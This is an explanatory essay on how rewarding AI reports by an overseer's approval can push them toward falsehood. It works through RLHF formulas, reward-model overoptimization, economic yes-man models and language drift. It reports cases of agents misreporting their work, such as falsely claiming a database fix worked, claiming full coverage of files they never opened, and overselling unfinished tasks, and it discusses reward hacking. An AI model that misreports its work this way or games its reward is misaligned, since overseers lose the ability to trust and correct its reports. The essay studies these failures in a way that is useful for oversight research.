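# What happens to AI reports when the overseer's own judgment is the reward

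## What does it mean to reward a report by how its overseer judges it?

AI developers often train a language model by having an *overseer*, who may be a person or a model, read and score its messages, and then adjusting the model so that messages like the high-scoring ones become more likely. A *report* is any message in which an AI system tells an overseer about the world, its work or its reasoning, including answers and explanations as well as status updates. *Approval* is the score an overseer gives a report after reading it, without checking the facts independently. Some researchers argue that training on approval moves reports toward whatever overseers reward, and away from the truth where the two differ.

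Coding agents, which edit files and run commands for developers, provide a simple example. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied logged conversations between developers and these agents. In one, a developer's server kept failing because database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables at start-up and reported that the change "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent looked again and found that its code discarded every database command because each block of commands began with a comment, so the edit had no effect.

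This developer could use the restart as a check. Suppose instead that the exchange were a training exercise and the person scoring it saw only the closing report. That person would have read a specific, plausible account of a sensible fix and would probably have given it a good score.

### From the situation to the training update

The *situation*, written $x$, is everything the agent has in front of it: the developer's complaint, the files, and the output of the commands it ran. The *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over messages $y$ given the situation. The agent draws a message from that distribution, the overseer reads and scores it, and a training algorithm slightly changes the numbers inside the model. A good score makes that message more probable in that situation, a bad score makes it less probable, and either effect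 usually extends to similar messages in similar situations.

Rewarding a report by how its overseer judges it is *reinforcement learning*, in which a system acts, receives a number as its reward, and changes to collect more reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat that at first switches the heater at random, earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and gradually settles on a sensible rule. With language models, the whole message usually counts as one action and earns one score. A report with nine true sentences and one false one gets a single number, which doesn't identify the false sentence.

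The arithmetic is easy to follow in a variant that Lambert describes, where the policy writes several messages for the same situation and the algorithm compares each score with the average of the others. Say the agent drafts three reports on the failed database fix. An overseer who sees nothing else gives 0.9 to a confident claim of success, 0.4 to a statement that the fix is in place but untested, and 0.2 to an admission that it does not work. The confident claim comes out 0.6 above the average of its rivals, the cautious statement 0.15 below and the admission 0.45 below. So the update makes the one false report more likely and both true ones less likely. (The scores are invented; an overseer who prized candor would produce different ones.)

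Training can require scores for many messages, and human readers are slow and expensive. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) addresses this in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and fit a *reward model*, a second model that predicts those preferences. They then train the policy against the reward model's scores. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the early system whose method became standard, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

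The reward model usually gives each answer a number $r$ and predicts that a person will prefer answer A to answer B with probability $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability. The model is fitted only to the choices people made, and the record of a choice is the same whether they picked a confident report because it was accurate or because it was confident.

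Most RLHF training also includes a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving away from the starting model. The policy then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another; it is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly reward can reshape messages, since a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to where it began. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason for the penalty: a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Some recent developers leave it out all the same, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*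 (2026). Even where developers keep it, it is a charge for distance and not for falsehood. A false report that the starting model would readily have written costs very little.

A *machine judge* is a language model that grades messages according to written instructions, in place of a human reader or a reward model. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five such judges on records of customer-service agents. When an agent had used words that implied success ("successfully", "has been processed"), the judges rated the task as more complete by 0.27 to 0.36 points, regardless of what had happened.

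Many current models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers can score this text too. Lambert describes *process reward models*, which grade each step of the reasoning separately. A chain of thought becomes a report in the same sense as the closing message once an overseer reads and scores it.

### Three rewards

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) separate three quantities that people loosely call "the reward", and base an experiment with human evaluators on the distinction.

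The true reward, $R^*$, measures what the developers actually want, which for a report is correctness. It is 1 if the report is right and 0 if it is wrong. Determining which generally takes *ground truth*, a check of the facts that does not depend on how the report reads, such as a full test suite or a panel of experts with no time limit. Such experts cost too much to consult throughout training.

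The overseer's judgment, $R^{\text{human}}$, is what a reader with limited time concludes. Wen and colleagues list the known weaknesses of such readers, who overlook subtle errors and tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. (The superscript comes from their paper; where the overseer is a machine, its verdict takes the same place.)

The training stand-in, $R^{\text{train}}$, is the automatic score the algorithm uses, most often the output of a reward model. It is an easily computed approximation of the overseer's judgment, and it is the only reward the policy receives.

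The failed database fix shows how they come apart. The verdicts below are again illustrative.

| Report on the failed fix | True reward $R^*$ | Overseer's judgment $R^{\text{human}}$ | Training stand-in $R^{\text{train}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tables now exist before anything looks for them. | 0 | High: specific and plausible | High |
| The same claim as a two-page checklist, with a tick on every line | 0 | Low: the reader smells padding | High: long, assured answers won many past comparisons |
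| The code is in place, but nobody has restarted the server. | 1 | Middling | Middling |
| The fix fails, because the routine discards every command. | 1 | Low: the task is not done | Low |

The true reward here depends on whether the report is accurate rather than whether the task succeeded. All four reports describe the same failed repair, and two of them are correct. Yang and colleagues stress this distinction because an agent can accurately describe unfinished work or misdescribe work that succeeded. In another of their cases, an agent created four new to-do files as instructed, but reported the total as fourteen instead of ten.

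The padded checklist earns a high score from the stand-in and a low one from the reader. This is *reward hacking*, obtaining a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Wen and colleagues cite a summarizing model whose developers rewarded it with ROUGE, an automatic score for summaries; it learned to write barely readable summaries. Anyone who looks at such output can reject it. The plain false claim in the top row is more troublesome, because the overseer's judgment matches the stand-in's score and both are wrong.

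Wen and colleagues also point out that fooling people should be harder than fooling the stand-in, because the policy never observes human judgment directly during training. It can learn to exploit a human weakness only if the stand-in has inherited that weakness. Experiments are needed to show whether stand-ins inherit enough of these weaknesses for the policy to learn to fool people.

### Drift, error and planned deception

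*Report drift* is a change in the content or wording of reports over training, caused by the overseer's approval rather than by the facts reported. It is easy to confuse with two more familiar ways a report can be false.

In an ordinary error, the model reports something false without detecting that it is false. It may have misread a file, miscounted, or inferred from a successful build that a feature works. The miscounted to-do files look like ordinary errors. In planned deception, the model chooses a false message because the reader's false belief will serve its goal. Researchers who study such deception typically give the model a goal to protect or a misdeed to conceal.

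Drift can occur whether or not the agent knows its report is false, and it doesn't require a plan. If overseers liked sentences of the form "this ensures the tables exist", and training therefore made such sentences more probable after any edit to start-up code, an agent might write one with no information that the fix failed, or it might have that information in its own records and leave it out. Both cases are drift, because overseers' approval made the sentence more probable. One false report is therefore not enough to diagnose drift. The database report might be an honest mistake that the agent would have made before any RLHF.

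Because intent is hard to establish, some researchers measure overclaiming without it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, count an agent as overclaiming when its final response asserts an action, or a level of completion, that its own records contradict. They asked twelve models to review collections of files, all short enough for the models to read in full, and applied a lenient test under which a single distinctive line counted as opening a file. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent still left at least one file unopened. Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4 percent were misleading because the agent either claimed full coverage or did not mention the gap. The prompts contained no pressure or instruction to conceal anything. Since the contradicting evidence was in the agents' own records, lack of information is a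 poor explanation for many of these cases, though an agent can lose track of what it has done.

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, is a more personal account, based mostly on work with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Its author found that the models often oversold unfinished work on large, hard-to-check tasks, but typically admitted at once that they had not completed the instructions when asked directly. A committed deceiver would be unlikely to admit this so readily, and the admission also suggests that the model could have recognized the work was unfinished when it wrote its report. The essay speculates that the pattern comes from a mix of habits that scored well in training because of how developers grade hard-to-check work. This explanation is based on one person's unusually demanding use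 of the models.

### The claim, and what would count against it

The claim is about how a policy's reports in the same situations differ before and after training on approval. If overseers tend to credit some kind of false report, or to mark down some kind of true one, the claim is that training makes the policy more likely to give the reports they credit. Training should also favor accurate reports where the overseers' judgment is accurate, so the claim does not imply that training on approval makes reports worse overall.

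Wen and colleagues derive two signs to look for. The first is that approval should rise more than correctness does. The second is that overseers should make more mistakes when judging the trained model's output, and in particular should have a higher *false positive rate*, the share of wrong outputs that they accept as right. They compute that rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Otherwise the rate could change because the model fails different questions, even if its wrong answers are no more convincing.

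The claim that rewarding approval pulls reports away from the truth would fail in a setting where approval and correctness rose together, or where overseers caught wrong reports as often after training as before. If the same change appeared in a model trained only against ground truth, approval could not be the cause. And if reports drifted no further after long training with a small KL coefficient than after brief training with a large one, it would be hard to attribute the drift to the reward.

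Counts of misleading reports from finished models can't show whether training caused the problem, because they lack a comparison with an earlier version. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 sampled work reports (37.24 percent), so the problem was common in the conversations they sampled. Failing agents don't always claim success, however. Among 1,730 failed customer-service tasks, Advani classed 616 as false claims of success, 753 as honest failures and 361 as unclear. For coding agents, Yang and colleagues hypothesize that current rewards favor apparent completion over faithful reporting, and they propose testing this with a training experiment that gives feedback on individual claims.

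## Why would rewarding approval pull reports away from the truth?

The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution, which gives the effect of approval on the probability of every report. For a single situation, with $x$ left out of the notation and $r(y)$ standing for the approval that report $y$ earns in training, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

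Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the approval term can move inside the logarithm, and the whole expression becomes

$$\beta\log Z\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over all reports, which makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to one. $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL term is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. *RLVF* (2024), a paper on training models with verbal feedback, traces the result to Peters and Schaal (2007). The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the solution as a tilt of the starting model toward high-reward responses.

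Training multiplies each report's starting probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales. That factor includes the overseer's approval, $r(y)$, but not the facts of the situation. A true report therefore becomes more likely relative to a false one only if the overseer approves of it more. The starting model may heavily favor true reports, but approval can strengthen or weaken that preference.

The table shows three reports the agent might send after a task has failed. The approvals and starting probabilities are invented, and the last three columns follow from the formula.

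| Report on the failed task | Approval | Starting probability | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.25$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: the task failed | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Vague | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| False: a detailed claim of success | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Average approval | | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

With a strong penalty ($\beta = 1$), the honest report remains more likely than the false one. It starts out favored 14 to 1, and the false report's approval score is only 0.7 higher, which multiplies the false report's odds by $e^{0.7}$, or about 2. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same difference in approval multiplies those odds by $e^{7}$, or about 1,100, so the false report becomes more likely.

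As $\beta$ shrinks, the vague report first becomes more common and then less common. It is the most likely of the three for $\beta$ between roughly 0.39 and 0.19, so moderate pressure in this example produces more evasion than lies. A report gains probability when its approval exceeds $\beta\log Z$, a kind of average that leans further toward the top scores as $\beta$ shrinks. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) derives the solution in this form, with each action's advantage over that average in the exponent. The vague report's approval of 0.6 is above the threshold of 0.36 at $\beta = 1$ but below the threshold of 0.62 at $\beta = 0.1$.

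### Four conditions for drift

The formula describes a policy that training has optimized completely in one situation. Real training approximates it, sometimes loosely. Allowing for that, reports should drift toward falsehood when four things are true together:

1. Some false report earns more approval than the honest one.
2. Training can find that report.
3. The pressure from approval outweighs the anchor to the starting model.
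4. Doing the work properly is a harder route to the same score.

A false report can outscore an honest one even if the overseer is right most of the time, as long as there is one recognizable kind of situation in which the overseer credits a false claim. Advani's tests show that such situations exist, because the machine judges added about 0.3 points for words that implied success. If a developer used a score like that as the reward with $\beta = 0.1$, the bonus would multiply the odds of success wording by about 20. Advani did not train anything against those judges, so the factor of 20 only illustrates how a modest scoring bias could grow.

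Whether training can find the false report depends on what the policy already writes. The derivation in *From Approximation to Emergence* assumes that the starting model gives some probability to every report the trained policy might send, because training can't raise a probability that starts at zero. Language models rarely assign exactly zero to a sentence, but the training algorithm learns only from reports the policy drafts. If the policy drafts 16 reports in a situation, a false claim with a starting probability of 0.05 has a 56 percent chance of appearing at least once. If the starting probability is 0.0001, the chance is under 0.2 percent. Rare reports can still become common in stages, because rewarding slightly rosy wording also makes rosier wording more likely, and the algorithm can then reward that.

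The balance between pressure and anchor has a simple form. The false report overtakes the honest one when

$$r_{\text{false}}-r_{\text{honest}}\;>\;\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{honest})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{false})}.$$

In the example, the left side is 0.7 and the logarithm is about 2.64, so the false report moves ahead once $\beta$ falls below 0.27. Some developers loosen the anchor without changing $\beta$, by periodically replacing the starting model in the penalty with the current policy, so that the penalty measures distance from the new position. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that optimizing fully $k$ times with such resets leads to the same policy as dividing $\beta$ by $k$. Ten rounds at $\beta = 1$ would take the agent from the honest-looking column of the table to the one where 79 percent of its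 reports on failed tasks are false. In the paper's experiments, resets and a smaller $\beta$ gave matching reward-model scores, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets, so the path training takes can matter as well as the formula's endpoint.

The condition about doing the work arises because an agent usually chooses its actions as well as its closing report. Treat the edits and the report as one long message. Suppose that on a hard task the starting model makes a working repair, and truthfully reports it, in 2 percent of attempts. In the other 98 percent it fails, and in one failure out of twenty it claims success anyway, which comes to 4.9 percent of all attempts. An overseer who reads only the report gives both kinds of success claim 0.9. Training multiplies both by the same factor, so their ratio never changes: 71 percent of success claims are false at the start, and 71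 percent are false at the end, when success claims make up nearly all the reports. Now let the task be easy, with working repairs in 80 percent of attempts. False claims are then 1 percent of attempts, about one success claim in 81, and the same training mostly replaces admitted failures with real repairs. (Training may also improve the agent's skill at repairs, which would help honesty on hard tasks. The formula leaves that out.)

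### Why approval and accuracy can rise together and then part

Approval training often improves answers, at least at first, and the same formula can explain why. Suppose a starting model answers a question with a careless wrong answer 50 percent of the time, a correct answer 49 percent of the time and a polished wrong answer 1 percent of the time. The overseer recognizes that the careless answer is wrong and scores it 0.2, but scores the correct answer 0.7 and the polished wrong answer 1.0. At $\beta = 0.2$, the correct answer's share rises from 49 to 85 percent because training has removed most of the careless answers. At $\beta = 0.05$, its share falls to 11 percent, and nearly all the other answers are the polished wrong one. Average approval rises throughout, from 0.45 to 0.69 to 0.97, so someone who tracked only approval would not see that correct answers had become less common.

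In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured a rise and fall of this kind in language models. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, in place of human labelers. It chose between the answers in 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller *proxy* models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimized answers against a proxy model and recorded how the gold model scored them. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, peaked and then declined.

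They fitted two curves to the gold score $R$, as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-c\log d),\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-c\,d).$$

The left-hand curve is for reinforcement learning, and the other is for *best-of-n* sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. The coefficient $a$ sets the early gain and $c$ the later loss, and their values differ between the two methods. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2c$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ form using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it held when they later tested it up to 60,000.

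Larger proxies had smaller loss coefficients. More comparison data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same distance from their starting points. A KL penalty worked like stopping early, because the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

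Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the decline. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, then each extra point of proxy score brings a fixed fraction of a point of gold score on average, or half a point if the noise varies as much as the gold score. The gold score would then rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would not fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. In their example, longer answers are usually better, so a proxy may learn that longer is always better, and optimization then makes answers so long that this is no longer true.

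This is indirect evidence about truth, because the gold model itself scores how answers read. In Wen and colleagues' terms, the curves track the gap between the proxy used in training and the overseer's judgment, but not the gap between that judgment and correctness. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, and mention labelers who choose options that only appear to match what they want. If a policy exploited errors that the overseer shares with the proxy, the gold score would keep rising while accuracy fell.

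*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer, so the standard was still a judge's preference rather than truth. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline in this measure and may have worsened it, which suggests that overoptimization is not only a preference for long answers.

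Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a given amount of preference data can carry a policy. In their model the improvement in gold reward cannot exceed

$$s\,\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ the number of comparisons, $s$ the spread of gold rewards among possible answers, and $p$ the fraction of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm of the data, moving further from the starting model raises the ceiling no more and risks overoptimization. The logarithm makes data a weak remedy. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the ceiling by only about 40 percent. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, matched the predicted form closely. Their labels contain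 random noise but no systematic error. If human readers consistently preferred confident falsehoods, more comparisons would teach the reward model that preference more exactly.

### What economists knew about yes men

The difference between random and systematic error also matters in economic models of employees who report to a boss. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) found that paying workers based on a supervisor's subjective evaluation gives them a reason to conform to the supervisor's opinion. This motive arises because the firm needs to make people work.

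*Why Yes Men*, an Overcoming Bias blog post on the paper, describes the basic model. A boss wants to know a number, such as the best value of a design parameter. A worker can investigate and estimate it, and the estimate improves with effort. The boss also has a rough estimate. Because nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can reward careful work only by paying the worker for agreeing with the boss's estimate.

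Suppose the worker's pay falls with the square of the difference between the report and the boss's estimate. The worker then earns most by reporting the best available prediction of that estimate. If the boss's errors are pure noise, this prediction is the same as the worker's best estimate of the truth, so an honest report earns the most. Once the worker learns which way the boss leans, the prediction shifts away from the worker's estimate of the truth. A worker who measures 100 and knows that the boss has 80 in mind earns most by reporting 80.

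An overseer's mistakes distort reports mainly when they are predictable. Reinforcement learning is good at finding predictable mistakes because the policy receives scores on thousands of messages, and the random errors average out. This can happen even if the policy doesn't model the overseer.

The Overcoming Bias post objects that real bosses of yes men tend to announce their views, whereas a boss in the model should hide them until the worker has reported. It suggests that bosses want visible agreement because their own superiors judge them by it. The objection applies less to a trained policy, because an overseer who never states an opinion still gradually reveals it through the scores.

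An agent can also give slanted advice when its interests are close to the decision-maker's. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an agent who recommends one of several projects to a decision-maker who can also reject them all. The two agree on which project is better, but the agent gives no weight to what she could gain by rejecting them. When that gain is moderate, the agent leans toward projects that look better given what the decision-maker knows, even when another project would be better for both. A coding agent in the same position might recommend the repair that is easiest to approve, even though its report contains no false statement.

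### Can a wise overseer discount inflated reports?

A sensible reader who knows that agents exaggerate will mark their claims down. The standard model of this situation is Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. An informed sender transmits a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Talk is *cheap*, meaning that no message costs the sender anything, and the receiver cannot verify it. The receiver understands the sender's motives perfectly and draws the right inferences. Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender then reveals, in effect, only which of several intervals the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found errors in the proof that such outcomes exist and repaired it. The theorem stands.)

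A numerical example shows how much detail is lost. Suppose the quality of some work is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to estimate it exactly, and the sender wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the estimate's distance from the value they want. At a boundary between two intervals, the sender must be indifferent between the messages on either side, so each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias. Lecture notes from Columbia University derive this for a mirror-image version. With a bias of 0.1, each interval must be 0.4 longer than the one below, so at most two fit, and the receiver can learn only whether the quality is below or above 0.3. With a bias of 0.02, five intervals fit. With a bias of 0.25 or more, only one fits, and the messages carry no information. If the sender and receiver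 want the same estimate, there is an outcome in which the messages reveal the quality exactly, according to notes on MIT OpenCourseWare.

In cheap talk, any words could mark the two intervals. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) instead gives messages literal meanings and penalizes each lie more the further it is from the truth. The penalty might stand for random audits, the labor of falsifying evidence, or a dislike of lying. In the outcomes Kartik studies, almost every sender claims to be better than it is, even though it is penalized for exaggerating and the receiver corrects for the exaggeration. Telling the truth would not help a sender, because the receiver would mark down an honest report too. If senders usually add 0.1 and the receiver subtracts 0.1, the receiver takes an honest 0.6 to mean 0.5.

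The correction breaks down near the top of the scale. Senders whose work is worth 0.95 or 1.0 cannot add 0.1 to their claims, because no claim can exceed 1.0. In Kartik's model, if the penalty for lying is large enough, low-quality senders inflate by amounts the receiver can undo, while high-quality senders cluster on the highest claims, where the receiver cannot fully tell them apart. Reports approach the truth as the penalty grows without limit, but as it shrinks to zero, claims become extremely inflated and most senders make the same claim as others whose work differs in quality.

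In the three-report example, suppose half of all tasks succeed, and agents report every success with the same detailed claim that some agents make after failing. Before training, agents make the claim in 5 percent of failures, so an overseer who reads it can be 95 percent sure of success. After training at $\beta = 0.1$, they make it in 79 percent of failures, and the overseer should be only 56 percent sure, barely more than the 50 percent expected without reading the report. A fully rational overseer is not deceived, but loses most of the information the claim used to provide.

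The discount also doesn't necessarily stop the AI from inflating its reports. If this overseer's approval equaled the estimated chance of success, claiming success would now earn 0.56 instead of 0.95, but admitting failure would still earn zero.

During training, the overseer often cannot adjust at all. If a developer fits a reward model once, on comparisons between earlier messages, the approval for every wording is fixed in advance. The policy can then change its language through thousands of updates while "all tests pass" still receives the same reward as when the phrase was reliable. Kartik considers receivers who take claims at face value. If the sender has a probability $q$ of meeting one, it behaves as if it faced a penalty of intensity $q/(1-q)$ for departing from the claim that would suit it best with such a receiver. That claim is usually an exaggeration, so the penalty encourages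 overstatement. A frozen reward model is close to the extreme in which every receiver is credulous.

Developers can collect fresh judgments and refit the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated, but did not test, that splitting a policy's movement over a distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $c\,d\log k$ to the final gold score, assuming that their coefficients stay constant and that distances add up across rounds. The calculation also treats each new round of labels as correct by definition, so it covers inflation that readers notice and start to mark down, but not inflation that they continue to believe.

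### When honesty scores best

An honest report is often easier to produce than a false one, because the agent can copy it from its own records, while an invented success needs details that fit together. The formula represents this as a higher starting probability. In the example, the honest report started out 14 times as likely as the false one, and at $\beta = 0.1$ that lead offsets a shortfall in approval of up to 0.26. If the overseer scores the honest report lower by more than that, the false report becomes the more likely of the two.

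Honest reporting earns the most approval when approval tracks accuracy and the overseer's remaining errors are unpredictable. As the yes-man model shows, an agent can't slant its report toward errors it can't predict. Some scoring rules also make honesty optimal by design. Suppose an agent states a probability $p$ that its repair works and receives a score of $1-(o-p)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the repair works and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that believes the chance is 0.3 expects to score 0.79 if it reports 0.3 and 0.43 if it reports 0.9. Reporting its real belief gives it the highest expected score. But the rule requires the actual outcome. If the overseer's impression after reading is used as $o$ instead, the best report is the probability that the overseer will be convinced, so an agent whose writing convinces four in five readers does best by reporting 0.8.

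An overseer who can't see the outcome can still reward candor. If the approval for admitting failure in the three-report example rises from 0.2 to 0.7, with everything else unchanged, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the honest report has a probability of 0.60, and the false claim's probability falls from 0.79 to 0.32. The false claim still earns more approval, but the gap is now small enough that the honest report's higher starting probability outweighs it.

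Rewarding admissions of failure more generously, however, weakens the incentive to finish the job. A working repair earns 0.9, so finishing now gains an agent 0.2 over admitting failure, where it used to gain 0.7. Prendergast identified the same trade-off in firms. A company may do best to give up incentive pay and accept less effort so that its workers stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that the trade-off is inevitable. They show that optimally designed "integrity contracts" can induce a worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully. But a reward model fitted to readers' preferences is not designed that way. Fact checks would ease the trade-off by lowering the score of false claims rather than raising the score of admissions.

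## Does the wording change, or what the words mean?

In the three-report example, every message kept the same meaning, and training changed only how often an agent sent each one. Training can also change the language itself. Agents that learn to complete a task by exchanging words tend to invent a language of their own, which Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) call *language drift* in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*.

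Researchers met the problem in games for two cooperating agents. *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) traces one of the oldest to Lewis in 1969. In this game, one player describes a picture and the other has to find it among several. Neural networks that start such a game with no language can become very good at it, using codes that people cannot read. Agents that already know a human language can also drift away from it. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) describes a 2017 experiment which found that such agents, trained to negotiate, could gradually diverge from readable English. The 2017 team alternated reward training with imitation of human dialogues to prevent this.

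### Translating through a pivot language

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measures the drift in a translation game. Agent A translates a French sentence into English and passes only the English to agent B, which translates it into German. A's reward is the log probability that B gives to the correct German sentence, so it doesn't depend on whether A's English is good. B trains on A's messages at the same time, so it can adapt to whatever A sends. Both agents first learned to translate using transcripts of talks, then played the game with photo captions.

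The researchers scored both translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation (higher is better). Ranges in the table cover scores from language models trained on different texts.

| Training in the game | English message (BLEU) | Final German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only B learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, no constraint | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both learn, image constraint | 14.20 | 26.23 |
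| Both learn, fluency constraint | 21.63–25.05 | 26.88–27.67 |
| Both learn, both constraints | 23.65–26.24 | 27.82–28.08 |

Without constraints, the German improved by 8 points while the English lost more than half its score. About three-quarters of that improvement also occurred with A frozen, so letting A's English change added roughly two points. Some messages became repetitive, and one repeated "table" six times in a row. In one trained pair, A wrote "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions whose reference translation contained "child", and in the examples that Lee and colleagues print, B correctly translated "punk" as *Kind*. No training text had linked the two words.

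The fluency constraint added a second term to A's reward, the log probability that a separate language model gave to the English message. It restored grammar much better than content. On a test with other sentences, A reproduced 72 percent of the reference's determiners (words like "the"), up from 57 percent. Its recall of nouns rose only from 38 to 39 percent, and its recall of adjectives fell from 32 to 21 percent. For example, "a man in a black jacket" became "a man in a jacket". A also filled its messages with quotation marks, which are common in the texts that language models learn from but rare in photo captions.

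The image constraint rewarded A when a separate model could match its message to the photograph. This did little for the English on its own, but combined with the fluency constraint it raised adjective recall to 33 percent, and Lee and colleagues no longer found substitutions like "punk". Agents with only the fluency constraint scored slightly better on fluency than agents with both, but their English was further from the reference translations, so someone judging by fluency alone would have picked the worse translator.

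### Form, content and shared readings

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) divides language drift into three kinds. It uses a picture game in which a speaker and a listener see the same two cartoon scenes, but only the speaker knows which is the target. The speaker sends a message, the listener picks a scene, and both gain a point if the choice is right or lose one if it is wrong.

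*Structural drift* is a loss of fluency or grammar. One speaker produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. The researchers measured this drift by the log probability of a message under a general language model. *Semantic drift* is a mismatch between the ordinary meaning of a message and what it describes, as when a speaker wrote "tree" for the ground. The researchers measured it by the log probability of the message given the target picture. *Pragmatic drift* is a gap between how the speaker and listener both interpret a message and how a person would interpret it. The researchers measured it by how much more often the listener trained with the speaker picks the right scene than people do.

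The table gives results on the harder pairs of scenes, where guessing would be right half the time. The captioner is a model trained on human captions to describe pictures.

| Speaker | Co-trained listener | People | Fluency (log probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner, no reward training | 0.77 | 0.78 | −8.6 |
| Captioner trained on reward | 0.82 | 0.62 | −442 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.69 | −11.8 |
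| No human language at the start | 0.98 | 0.50 | not measured |
| Frozen captioner, trained selector | 0.83 | 0.86 | −10.0 |

The KL penalty restored almost all of the lost fluency, but people still understood the penalized speaker less well than the captioner trained without reward. The last speaker avoided most of the damage by keeping the captioner unchanged. It drew 20 sentences from the captioner and used reward only to learn which one to send.

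These speakers could still write bad sentences, so their failures with people might all have come from poor grammar or wrong descriptions. To rule that out, Lazaridou and colleagues ran a version in which the speaker could only choose among captions that humans had written for the target scene, so every message was fluent and true. When training changed only the part of the speaker that chose the caption, the co-trained listener picked the right scene 88 percent of the time and people did so 92 percent of the time. When training also changed the speaker's image network, the listener scored 92 percent and people scored 90. When it changed both agents' image networks, the listener rose to 96 percent and people fell to 88.

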